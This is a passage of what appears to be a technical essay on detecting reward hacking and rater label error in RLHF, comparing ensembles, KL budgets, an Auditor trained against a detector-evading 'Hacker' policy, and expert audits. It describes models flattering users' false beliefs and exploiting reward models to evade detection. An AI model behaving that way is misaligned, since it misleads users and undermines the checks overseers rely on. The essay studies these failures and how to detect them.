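where r̄ is the average score and u is the spread between the members. A stricter version uses the lowest score. The reference distribution is implicit: the members should agree where the comparisons constrain them and differ elsewhere. According to Yu and colleagues, experiments by Eisenstein and others in 2023 showed that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, point to the limitation that reward models trained on the same data share its biases.

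More data can weaken this protection. Suppose each member estimates the gap between flattery and correction from its own sample of raters, 73 percent of whom prefer flattery. With 100 labels per member, the estimates typically differ by 0.23 points. Subtracting that spread from the score of a flattering answer lowers the flattering share at beta = 2 from 65 to 54 percent. With 10,000 labels per member, all the members have learned the bias accurately, so the spread is only 0.02 points and the subtraction lowers the share only to 64 percent.

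Dropout takes less compute and estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. The developer scores the same response several times, disabling a random part of the network each time, and uses the spread of the scores as u. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, tried this penalty on policies about the size of GPT-2, using four passes per response. He compared answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints and counted a transition as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the score from a Claude judge fell.

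| Training with no KL penalty | Reward hacking | Learned reward and judge's score both rose |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty penalty | 37 of 256 (14.5%) | 26 of 256 |
| λ = 0.1 | 29 of 256 (11.3%) | 27 of 256 |
| λ = 0.5 | 28 of 256 (10.9%) | 19 of 256 |

For λ = 0.5, the 95 percent interval for the change in reward hacking runs from a fall of 9.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.3, so the experiment does not establish that the penalty worked. At that strength there were nine fewer cases of hacking, but also seven fewer transitions in which both scores improved. Abahana presents the result as directional evidence and calls for repeated runs.

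### KL budgets

A KL budget limits how far the policy may move from the base policy, either by applying the usual KL penalty or by stopping training at a set divergence. The reference distribution is the base policy, so this alarm does not depend on how the reward model represents a response.

A tight enough divergence budget would limit flattery. Raising flattery from 20 to 65 percent on the tenant's prompt requires a divergence of 0.47 nats, and a budget of 0.1 nats would stop it at about 40 percent. But the same budget would also stop an excellent kind of answer at about 40 percent if it began at 20. Averaging over prompts weakens the limit. If one prompt in ten contains a mistaken belief and the policy changes only on those prompts, the same rise to 65 percent gives an average divergence of only 0.05 nats.

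In Abahana's runs with KL penalty weights of 0.005 and 0.01, only 1 of 128 transitions at each weight was reward hacking. The drawback was that neither the learned reward nor the judge's score moved in 99 transitions at 0.005 and 67 at 0.01, and both rose in only 1 and 3, respectively. The strongest penalty, 0.03, should have been the safest but had 12 hacking transitions. The counts are small and no runs were repeated, so this result could be specific to these runs.

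### A detector trained on exploits

Beigi and colleagues train a detector instead of measuring novelty directly. One policy, the Hacker, learns to earn high scores from a frozen reward model while avoiding detection. A small network, the Auditor, takes the reward model's activations as input and estimates the probability A(x, y) that response y to prompt x is genuine. After the two are trained against each other, an ordinary policy trains on the reward multiplied by A^γ, where γ controls how strongly a low A reduces the reward.

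The Auditor's positive examples are responses that raters preferred. Its negative examples come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the researchers filter them with

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

G is the Hacker's answer's score lead over the preferred answer, divided by the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. If the Hacker's, preferred and rejected answers score 4, 2 and 1, G is 2. C compares directions in activation space. It is 1 if the step from the rejected answer to the Hacker's points the same way as the step from the rejected answer to the preferred one. A response becomes a negative example only if it scores too well and differs from the rejected answer in a direction that the rater did not favour.

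This assumes that the rater chose well. Suppose raters compare a flattering and a correcting answer to each of 100 prompts like the tenant's, and prefer the flattering one in 73 cases. The Hacker flatters every time. In those 73 cases, its answer scores no higher than the preferred one, so S is zero and flattery appears only as a positive example. In the other 27, its answer scores higher than the preferred correction and closely resembles the rejected answer, so S is near 1 and flattery becomes a negative example.

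If 73 raters had instead preferred the accurate answer to the flattering one, the arithmetic would be the same, and the accurate answers in the other 27 cases would become the negative examples. S has the same value whether the majority is biased or right. The difference comes from another step, in which Beigi and colleagues check the preferred responses against task-specific ground truth. If that check removes flattering answers from the positive examples, the Auditor can learn to reject flattery. It is then no longer a pure novelty alarm, because it has evidence about quality. Beigi and colleagues caution that failures aligned with the rater's preference, or caused by deficient preference data, may need other remedies.

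They compared the method with several others on sycophancy, which they measured by whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 |
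| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 |

Every method reduced sycophancy, which seems to contradict the calculations for the tenant. This is partly because the KL penalty, the ensemble and InfoRM weakened optimisation in general. They removed 41 to 71 percent of the rise in sycophancy, but also 26 to 41 percent of the rise in helpfulness. Learning error may explain the rest, since the experiment does not distinguish flattery that raters preferred from flattery that the reward model overrated on its own. The Auditor removed 93 percent of the rise in sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness, but left the base policy's own sycophancy in place.

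The Auditor also works best on the kinds of exploits it has seen. When the researchers trained it on sycophancy and evaluated it on excessive length, or the reverse, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77. When they either trained or evaluated it on programs that cheat on their tests, its AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above chance.

### Reference distributions compared

| Alarm | Reference distribution | What it detected or reduced | Effect of more flattery in the tenant's case |
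|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | None in the formula; the developer chooses comparisons to set the threshold | Translated or scrambled text, weakly | Average energy falls, so comparisons look more familiar |
| Latent distance | The supervised model's responses | Repetition, excessive caution, answers off the topic | Flagged share rises from 1.0 to 1.3% |
| Prediction error | The policy's own answers to training questions | Wrong or badly formatted answers to reasoning problems | None, if the predictor imitates both kinds of answer equally well |
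| Ensemble or dropout | The comparisons behind the reward model, implicitly | Some reward hacking; the dropout result is uncertain | Weak, and weaker as labels accumulate |
| KL budget | The base policy | Reward hacking and sycophancy, along with some improvement | 0.47 nats on the prompt |
| Trained Auditor | Preferred responses, contrasted with the Hacker's | Sycophancy, excessive length, cheating on tests | Depends on the check against ground truth |

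None of these references consists of responses known to be good, except where a check has verified the Auditor's positive examples. The choice of reference can even reverse which of two answers the alarm rates as more unusual. Suppose developers refresh the latent distance alarm with answers from the optimised policy, 65 percent of which are flattering. On the latent number that records flattery, a correcting answer is then more unusual than a flattering one, at 1.4 standard deviations from the mean compared with 0.7.

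### False alarms and better answers

Beigi and colleagues report that the Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4 to 6.8 percent of genuine responses and missed 5.2 to 8.6 percent of exploits, depending on the type of exploit. These error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 for each type, but another of their experiments gives an average of 0.82, so the two results must come from different test data. In one test, the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploits came from the Hacker, so some of the separation between them may reflect who wrote the text.

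Even low error rates produce many false alarms when failures are rare. For sycophancy, the Auditor flagged 6.8 percent of genuine responses and missed 8.6 percent of exploits. At those rates, if 1 percent of 10,000 responses are exploits, it catches about 91 and raises 673 false alarms. When exploits make up 26 percent, the share that sycophantic exploitation reached in the experiment, more than four in five alarms are correct. The alarm is therefore least reliable early in a run, when stopping the run would prevent the most harm.

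Abahana's early-warning model had the same difficulty. It predicted which prompts would show reward hacking next, using the state of a run before each transition, including reward, uncertainty, KL divergence and the judges' earlier scores. It caught 79 percent of these cases, but only one alarm in six was correct. The same prompts and runs could appear in both the training and test data, so the model might do worse on a new run. Abahana recommends using such a model to choose which responses to examine more closely, not to certify that a run is safe.

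Whether better answers tend to be novel depends on the task. On GSM8K the policy was usually right, so typical answers were mostly correct and penalising unusual ones did little harm. In the InfoRM experiments, responses that GPT-4 considered normal stayed close to the supervised ones even after training had improved the policy, so improvement did not usually require novelty there either. But "normal" meant only that a response lacked three obvious faults, and the researchers did not separately count how often the best answers set off the alarm.

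A density alarm will flag a policy that improves by finding rare, excellent answers. In the earlier variant of the tenant's case, a few corrections are unusually clear explanations, which score highest and make up 0.8 percent of the base policy's answers. An alarm that flags any kind of answer rarer than 1 percent under the base policy will flag all of these explanations and none of the flattering answers. At beta = 3, optimisation cuts flattery to 6 percent of answers and raises the clear explanations to 93 percent, so the alarm flags nearly every answer from the improved policy.

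## Why an alarm that reads only inputs cannot identify label error

An alarm cannot tell biased labels from sound ones if everything it reads could equally have come from either. Most of the alarms described so far barely reacted when flattery spread through the tenant's answers. A better design might react more strongly, but it would have the same limit. We can see why by comparing two worlds that look the same to the monitor.

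### Two worlds with the same data

The tenant again writes, "I'm fairly sure a landlord can never come in without notice", and does not name a country. In one world, the tenant's country allows entry in an emergency, so the belief is false and raters who prefer answers that agree with the tenant are rewarding flattery. In the other world, the law has no such exception, so the tenant is right and raters who make the same choices are rewarding accuracy. The base policy writes the same answers in both worlds, and the raters choose between them with the same probabilities.

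| | Biased labels | Sound labels |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's belief | False | True |
| Raters who pick agreement | 73% | 73% |
| Learned reward gap in favour of agreement | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Agreeing answers before → after optimisation at beta = 2 | 20% → 65% | 20% → 65% |
| KL divergence from the base policy | 0.47 nats | 0.47 nats |
| Average energy score after optimisation | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| Answers that the latent distance alarm flags | 1.3% | 1.3% |
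| Raters who would pick agreement if they applied the developers' standard | 10% | 73% |
| Label error | 3.2 points | 0 |

A monitor can record every row of the table except the first and the last two. The two worlds could also differ in what the developers want rather than in the law. One team may want mistakes corrected, while another wants a conversation partner for language learners that goes along with whatever the learner says.

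The argument has three premises:

1. An alarm computes its output from recorded data, such as prompts, responses, labels, scores, activations and network weights. It may also use random numbers of its own.
2. For a world with biased labels, there is a possible world with sound labels in which all these data have the same probability distribution.
3. The same calculation, applied to data with the same distribution, gives results with the same distribution.

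It follows that

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{biased labels})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{sound labels})$$

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false alarm rate. An alarm that catches 90 percent of biased cases therefore also goes off in 90 percent of the matching sound ones. The two rates are equal at every threshold, so the AUROC is 50 percent.

The first premise only defines an alarm, and the third is mathematics, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the second. The second premise is plausible because the intended reward plays no direct part in producing the data. Raters choose according to the rater reward, the network fits their choices, and the policy follows the network. If the intended reward changes but the rater reward does not, the data stay the same. Developers express their wishes in their instructions to raters, but the instructions do not show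 whether the raters followed them.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a closely related result for classifiers that return a list of plausible classes. The developer knows exactly how inputs and true classes went together in the old setting, and has unlimited inputs from the new setting but no true classes. Han and colleagues construct two possible worlds that are identical in everything the developer knows. In the first world, a certain class occurs in only one region of the new inputs. In the second, it also occurs in another region. A rule that must seldom miss the class in either world has to list it in both regions, and in the first world half of those listings are unnecessary. With more inputs, the developer could estimate more precisely how common each region is, but still couldn't tell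 which class belongs there. The proof also covers randomized rules.

A cautious developer faces the same problem. An alarm can flag nearly every answer that agrees with the tenant, but it will then also flag answers where the tenant is right.

### Confidence, ensembles, distances and new labels

A reward model's confidence depends only on its scores, so it is the same in both worlds. The argument also applies to more elaborate uses of confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that estimates a classifier's accuracy on new inputs without labels. In its experiments, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. For a reward model that agrees with raters on 85 percent of held-out comparisons, the method would find the confidence level that 85 percent of those comparisons exceed.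 If only 78 percent of new comparisons exceeded that level, it would estimate the model's accuracy on them as 78 percent.

Garg and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy on new inputs only if other assumptions fix the probability of each label given the input. Covariate shift is one such assumption, because it means the old labelling rule still applies to the new inputs. But they assume that the old labels are correct. If those labels came from biased raters, the 78 percent is an estimate of agreement with the raters, and it would be the same whether the raters were right or wrong.

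Using an ensemble of reward models adds no information about the intended reward. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one frozen language model and the same preference data, and differed only in a separately trained final layer. Their scores for the same response varied, with an average variance above 4 in each of four test sets. Since the data were identical, this spread came from the training process. It would be the same if the intended reward were different but the labels were unchanged.

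The latent distance of a response also depends only on the data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such distances are unreliable even for finding unfamiliar inputs. An input can lie far from the others in a network's feature space without coming from a different distribution, and a network can be uncertain about an ordinary input. They report that larger models, more data and training on example outliers do not remove the problem. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss flattery, because flattery was already in the training data.

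The argument also applies to new labels from the same raters. About 73 percent of fresh comparisons will favour agreement in either world, so the reward model will match them equally well in both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that earlier research on annotator bias mostly concerns fairly stable characteristics of the annotators. A bias of that kind will be present in every new batch.

### The blind spot in drift detection

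Engineers who monitor deployed classifiers have a related problem. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, distinguish virtual drift, which is covariate shift over time, from real drift, in which the right labels change but the inputs do not. Without labels, a monitor can detect virtual drift, whether or not real drift accompanies it, but cannot detect real drift alone. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, point out that many methods advertised as detectors of concept drift watch only the inputs, on the assumption that both kinds of change coincide.

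*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes to track changes in the labelling rule "vicariously", without labelled samples. This is possible only if a change in the rule is accompanied by some change in the inputs.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. The monitors tracked the distributions of borrowers' features and of a credit model's scores, along with two measures of the model's certainty. When Solozobov altered the borrowers' features, the feature monitor moved by up to 1.84 on an index for which 0.2 is a common alarm threshold. When only the loan outcomes were changed, none of the four monitors moved at all in any period. None of them uses outcomes, so no other result was possible, and Solozobov presents the test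 as a check on the structure of the method.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, define drift as present exactly when the data depend on time. A constant bias among raters is therefore not drift, and a drift detector would miss it even with access to every label.

The loan monitors had no labels, whereas the reward model's developer has many labels that may be wrong. A lender can wait for labels, because the borrower eventually repays or defaults. Solozobov puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. A developer who waits only gets more choices from the same raters, so label error is a harder problem than delayed labels.

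### A biased user who looks unbiased

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a two-worlds result about human behaviour. A simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from experience how often each succeeds. A biased user misperceives some outcomes, seeing a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An observer sees the user's choices but not the outcomes.

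An option with true success rate μ then appears to the biased user to succeed at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, options that succeed 20, 50, 60 and 35 percent of the time appear to the biased user to succeed 27, 45, 51 and 36 percent of the time. If an unbiased user starts with the same beliefs in a world where those apparent rates are the true ones, both users make the first choice with the same probabilities. After the same choice, they perceive a success with the same probability and update their beliefs in the same way, so their probabilities for the second choice also match. By induction, their histories of choices have the same distribution.

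Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the two users, using 10,000 simulated histories of up to 800 choices for each kind of user. The classifiers were right 50.0 percent of the time. They also did no better than chance with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, when failures look more like successes than real successes do. A user with these values comes to favour the worst option, but their choices look like those of an unbiased user for whom that option is best.

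The researchers then let the observer force an option to fail. This made it possible to detect confirmation bias, in which users discount evidence against what they already believe. After repeated failures, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two almost completely.

The impossibility proof concerns a fixed misperception, but the successful intervention concerns confirmation bias. If the misperception is fixed and v = 0, biased and unbiased users both see each forced failure as a failure, so forcing failures cannot distinguish them. If v is above zero, the intervention can distinguish them, but Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how quickly. They also leave open whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias. They tested no human users and warn that 16 forced failures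 in a row would be far too disruptive in practice.

A rater who leans towards flattery on every comparison resembles the user with the fixed misperception more than the one with confirmation bias. The closest thing to an intervention would be to show raters comparisons whose right answers the developer already knows. Their choices there could differ between the two worlds, so the second premise would fail. This requires evidence from outside the ordinary labels.

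### Changes in the policy's output

Optimising a biased reward visibly changes the policy's output. A rise in agreement from 20 to 65 percent is obvious within 100 answers, so an alarm that monitors the whole stream will go off. It will also go off if the tenant is right and the extra agreeing answers are an improvement.

An alarm that measures only the size of the change can also go off in both the biased and sound cases when the law stays fixed and the raters differ, which is arguably the better comparison. Suppose the tenant is wrong and 90 percent of raters prefer the correction. Optimisation at beta = 2 then cuts agreement from 20 to 0.3 percent instead of raising it to 65 percent. The data differ between the two cases, but both changes are large. Finding no agreeing answers among 100, where 20 are normal, is 5 standard deviations too few.

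The harmful run can cause either the larger or the smaller change, depending on the base policy. In this example, the biased run moves the policy by 0.47 nats and the sound run by 0.21. If the base policy had started out agreeing 80 percent of the time, the sound run would move it by 1.35 nats and the biased run by 0.12. Telling the runs apart requires knowing which direction of change is wrong, and that depends on the intended reward.

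The AI agents that found the injected biases in CheRRL presumably had some knowledge of this kind. They read the responses and could recognise that a good answer does not need self-praise. A purely statistical alarm cannot make that judgement. Solozobov cites a team monitoring supply-chain models for which every drift test was highly significant, but none of the drift mattered in practice.

### Disagreement among raters

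Labels can reveal some of their own errors when raters disagree. Let g* be the intended gap between the agreeing and correcting answers, b the error that all groups of raters share, and eᵢ the additional error of group i. The gap in that group's choices is

$$g_i=g^*+b+e_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_i-g_j=e_i-e_j$$

Comparing the groups cancels the error they share along with the intended gap. Suppose five vendors' raters show gaps of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At least four of the vendors must be off, because the gaps all differ. But the average of 1.0 could be exactly right, or it could be 3.2 points too high, as it is in the biased world.

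Errors that raters do not share can still matter a great deal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two datasets in which annotators' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Developers can therefore learn something about label quality from inconsistency, which they can measure without knowing the right answers. But consistent annotators are not necessarily better, since a rater who always picks the flattering answer is perfectly consistent.

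Ordinary comparisons may not show which kinds of rater are present. If each rater labels only one pair, a 73 percent vote for the response that agrees with the user could mean that every rater has a 73 percent chance of picking that response, or that 73 percent of raters always pick it and the rest never do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mixture of preferences among different raters, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Even a complete description of the groups would not identify which one judges as the developers wish.

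AI judges have the same limitation. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which combines several judges to train a policy, cautions that combining them reduces the biases peculiar to each judge but not those they share. It also warns against discarding the responses on which judges disagree most, because the one judge that disagrees may be the only one that detected a safety problem.

### Assumptions about what developers want

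The second premise fails if the developer can rule out one of the two worlds in advance. Han and colleagues likewise note that their theorem does not apply when an assumption links the old setting to the new one. For reward models, the useful assumptions are about the intended reward.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the InfoRM paper, explicitly assumes that length alone should not make an answer better, though it accepts that detail may matter to raters. If two answers have the same content but one is padded, and 60 percent of raters choose the padded one, then under this assumption the intended gap is zero and the label error is 0.41 points. Without the assumption, the preference may not be an error, because the raters may value longer answers and the developers may agree with them. The assumption is safe for padding but less safe when a user has asked for a 2,000-word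 story.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) puts such an assumption into a reward model. The model scores a response by adding up weights for named behaviours. The weights are fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model that judged responses by the constitution for Anthropic's Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. A second version of the model ruled out negative weights on desirable behaviours and positive weights on undesirable ones. The positive weight on sycophancy is evidence of label error only given the developers' view that sycophancy is undesirable; otherwise it just describes what the judge prefers. The method depends on developers listing and classifying behaviours, and two items about political arguments remained unconstrained.

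Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the data cannot supply the assumption, even with a general preference for simple explanations. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A rater who picks flattery may therefore want agreement and choose well, or want accuracy and choose badly.

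Preferring the simplest explanation of people's behaviour does not identify the right pair of wants and planning method. One of the simplest explanations is that people want exactly what they do, which rules out mistakes. Another reverses both parts, so that people want the opposite and always plan to fail. It produces the same behaviour and is about as simple as the explanation it reverses. The argument is partly informal, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to write it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions", which behaviour alone cannot supply.

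*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about reward signals. In its example, a robot observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. If that signal may be false, the robot could bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes may be false too. Unless something limits which signals can be wrong, the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

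### Outliers in InfoRM's latent space

The InfoRM experiments are weak evidence against the argument, even though hacked responses there were consistently outliers. GPT-4 identified those responses from a list of known faults, such as repetition and answers that missed the question. Raters would probably have rejected most of them, so the experiments are mainly evidence about learning error.

If the labels are biased toward flattery, however, flattering answers should not be outliers in InfoRM's latent space. That space should keep flattery as a relevant feature, as in the tenant's case, and the reference responses already include many flattering answers. This is an inference from the training objective; the experiments did not show it.

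The inference has a limit, because a policy can push a biased feature beyond its usual range. Suppose one of the 128 latent numbers measures flattery, and optimisation moves it 7 standard deviations from its mean. That number adds 49 to the squared distance, and the others add 127 on average. The total of 176 exceeds the threshold of 168, so the alarm will flag a typical response from this policy. It would also do so if the number measured clarity and the responses had become exceptionally clear.

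Excessive caution may be a case of this kind. On prompts that test for harmful answers, quality still declined somewhat by the end of training with InfoRM, and penalising outliers reduced the decline. Raters may have favoured cautious answers too much, which would be a label error, and the policy then took their preference to an extreme. Or they may have rightly favoured caution on dangerous requests, and the reward model wrongly extended it to harmless ones, which would be a learning error. The distance from the reference responses does not distinguish these two errors.

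### How to interpret an alarm

An alarm based on inputs, scores and the same raters' labels may well go off when the labels are biased, but it cannot distinguish that case from one in which the data are the same and the labels are unbiased. If the developer thought there was a 30 percent chance that the first of these two cases was the true one, the chance is still 30 percent whether or not the alarm goes off.

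Investigating past alarms can make later ones more informative. Suppose experts have investigated 50 earlier alarms on similar projects and traced 20 of them to label error. The developer can then reasonably estimate a chance of about 40 percent that the next alarm is due to label error. The alarm selects which cases to investigate, but that estimate comes from the experts' judgements of the answers.

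## Checks that can find label error

An expert who knows where the tenant lives can look up the law, and so can tell a flattering answer from an accurate one. The original labels lack this kind of evidence, which may be a fact about the world or a decision by the developers that some feature should not affect the score.

### Expert audits of a random sample

Suppose experts examine 300 randomly sampled answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1−p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

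$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

So the upper bound is about 1 percent. With n clean answers it is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean answers.

The bound covers only errors that the auditors can recognise. If they recognise half of all errors and find none in 300 answers, the upper bound on the true error rate is 2 percent. If they recognise only a fifth, it is 5 percent. If they share the tenant's mistaken belief about the law, they will pass every flattering answer, so the audit gives no upper bound on the rate of flattery.

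The average error rate can also be low when the rate on a few prompts is high. If one prompt in ten contains a mistaken belief, only about 30 of the 300 answers respond to such prompts, and 30 clean answers give an upper bound of 9.5 percent. A developer who suspects sycophancy should draw all 300 from prompts of that kind. An audit before optimisation can also miss an error that becomes common afterwards. At its original rate of one in a thousand, the invented statute has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in 300 answers to the tenant's question. After optimisation at beta = 5, it should appear about 39 times in the same number of answers.

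Experts can also judge the comparisons that trained the reward model, which measures label error directly. In the biased world, raters favour agreement 73 percent of the time, while the developers' standard implies 10 percent, and a hundred expert judgements are plenty to reveal the difference. For the milder bias, where raters split 53 to 47 on comparisons that should split evenly, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 1,100 expert judgements. These should come from several experts, because a single expert's leaning would affect all 1,100.

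Experts may not agree on a standard. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same mental health responses with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Interviews showed that the consistent differences between the psychiatrists came from incompatible clinical frameworks. Hiring more psychiatrists would average out random variation in the ratings, but developers would still have to choose a framework.

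### Pairs that differ in one attribute

The options in choice data typically differ in many ways at once (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026, *From Weights to Words*), so it is hard to tell why one response won. A test pair that differs in only one way can remove most of that ambiguity. For example, the pair could be two versions of an answer that corrects the tenant, identical except that one adds a compliment on the tenant's knowledge of housing law. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero of the scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the difference is the reward for the compliment.

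This doesn't work directly for agreement, because an answer that corrects the tenant can't be changed to agree without becoming false. A developer can instead keep both answers and change the prompt. Suppose the prompt names the country, and the accurate answer scores 1.5 points higher than the false one when the tenant expresses no opinion. If the accurate answer scores 1 point lower when the tenant expresses the false belief, the opinion alone has moved the gap by 2.5 points. A developer can tell that something is wrong without knowing the law, because the law doesn't depend on what the tenant believes. The test assumes that the developers want false beliefs corrected, and the team building a partner for language learners wouldn't want that.

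If a reward model scores responses much higher with a compliment than without one, it rewards compliments, but the gap doesn't show whether it learned to do so from the labels. Showing the same pairs of responses to the raters can separate learning error from label error. If the raters are indifferent to the compliment, the reward model has probably learned a shortcut.

Researchers now generate such pairs with language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that began with 50 response pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The method proposed reasons for each score gap, tested them with altered responses, and grouped those that passed into six possible reward-hacking mechanisms. To build more pairs, it kept the preferred response unchanged and had GPT-4o add one suspected feature to the rejected response while preserving its substance. In *BiasReducer* (2026), each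 attribute also has a measurable text signal, so researchers can check whether a rewrite changed the intended attribute.

Editing one attribute of a response rarely leaves everything else exactly the same. Adding a compliment, for example, also adds words, and Lamparth and colleagues note that features such as the number of exclamation marks are tied to length, since a very short response has little room for them. Small edits can also miss a bias that appears only when several features occur together. Finally, a person or program must propose the attribute before it can be tested.

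Bias tests are easier to interpret when the questions have known answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, mainly on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks such as GSM8K. If a reward model prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the answer key shows the error regardless of which answer raters preferred. This check works for arithmetic but not for advice or fiction, where reward models matter most.

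### Independent graders

A second grader can expose a label error only to the extent that it doesn't share it. In the biased world, a grader with a quarter of the raters' label error would put the gap in favour of agreement at −1.4 and pick agreement 20 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the raters. That is a poor estimate of the intended 10 percent, but it is far enough from the raters' figure to make the problem obvious. A grader with all of the raters' error would also pick agreement 73 percent of the time, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error.

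A disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. A grader that applied a nonexistent emergency exception could produce the same gap of −1.4 in the sound world, where the tenant is right, so someone still has to look up the law.

An AI judge is a convenient way to grade responses a second time, but it may have learned from preference data similar to the reward model's. Lamparth and colleagues advise using a judge that does not share the specification of the reward being optimised, because otherwise its verdicts will tend to follow that reward. Judges also have weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes tests that rewrite a response's style so that it no longer matches its quality. Other tests leave both responses unchanged and add misleading context, such as an appeal to majority opinion. The paper also cites earlier findings that judges tend to favour whichever response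 comes first, which a developer can check by swapping the order.

In an audit that Lamparth and colleagues summarise, Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy rewrote text to change one attribute at a time without changing the length. They scored the results with a Skywork reward model and with a leading language model as judge. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate attributes that the judge marked down. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details, and a fabricated quotation from a named official.

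These probably have different causes. Raters are unlikely to prefer triple spaces, so that looks like learning error. A rater who has no time to check quotations could easily prefer a response with a fabricated one, which would be label error. The audit compared the reward model with a judge, not with the raters, so it can't confirm either guess.

### Feature analysis and SEAL

Instead of testing one attribute at a time, researchers can list many features and estimate how much each contributes to the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, distinguish target features, which developers want the reward model to learn, from spoiler features, which it learns by accident. They measure the reward for each feature, its "feature imprint", with a regression:

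$$\hat r(x_i,y)=\alpha_i+\sum_\tau w_\tau\,f_\tau(x_i,y)+\varepsilon$$

Here f_τ is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 otherwise, and the imprint w_τ is the number of points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same. The term α_i accounts for whatever the two responses in pair i share, including the prompt.

The study used 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and two OpenAssistant reward models with 435 million parameters each. Both models had trained on other preference data, but only one had also trained on the Anthropic comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features, covering helpfulness, harmlessness and 17 spoilers. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without the Anthropic data and +2.09 in the one trained with it. The imprint of eloquence was positive in both models, at 1.40 without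 the Anthropic data and 0.81 with it.

Whether 0.81 points for eloquence is an error depends on what the developers value. Revel and colleagues class it as a spoiler, but a team that values clear prose might not. An imprint can also be misleading if the feature tends to occur with another feature that isn't on the list.

The second measure in SEAL is "alignment resistance", the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the human rejected. It was 26 percent after training on the Anthropic data. The table divides the pairs by whether each reward model agreed with the human choice.

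| Agreement with the human choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Both reward models | 48% | 86% |
| Only the model trained on these choices | 26% | 74% |
| Neither reward model | 18% | 34% |
| Only the earlier model | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo rated the two texts as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of pairs, so the last column covers only the remaining 27 percent. Where neither reward model agreed with the human, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched that of the reward models about two times in three. Those pairs are good candidates for an expert audit, because the human label may be wrong. But the language models could also be making the same mistake, and Revel and colleagues warn of circularity when language models are used to assess the alignment of other language models. When they checked pairs by hand, they also found that the two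 texts were often indistinguishable, so some of the resistance is probably noise.

Despite its name, alignment resistance does not measure label error, because, like held-out accuracy, it counts the human choice as correct.

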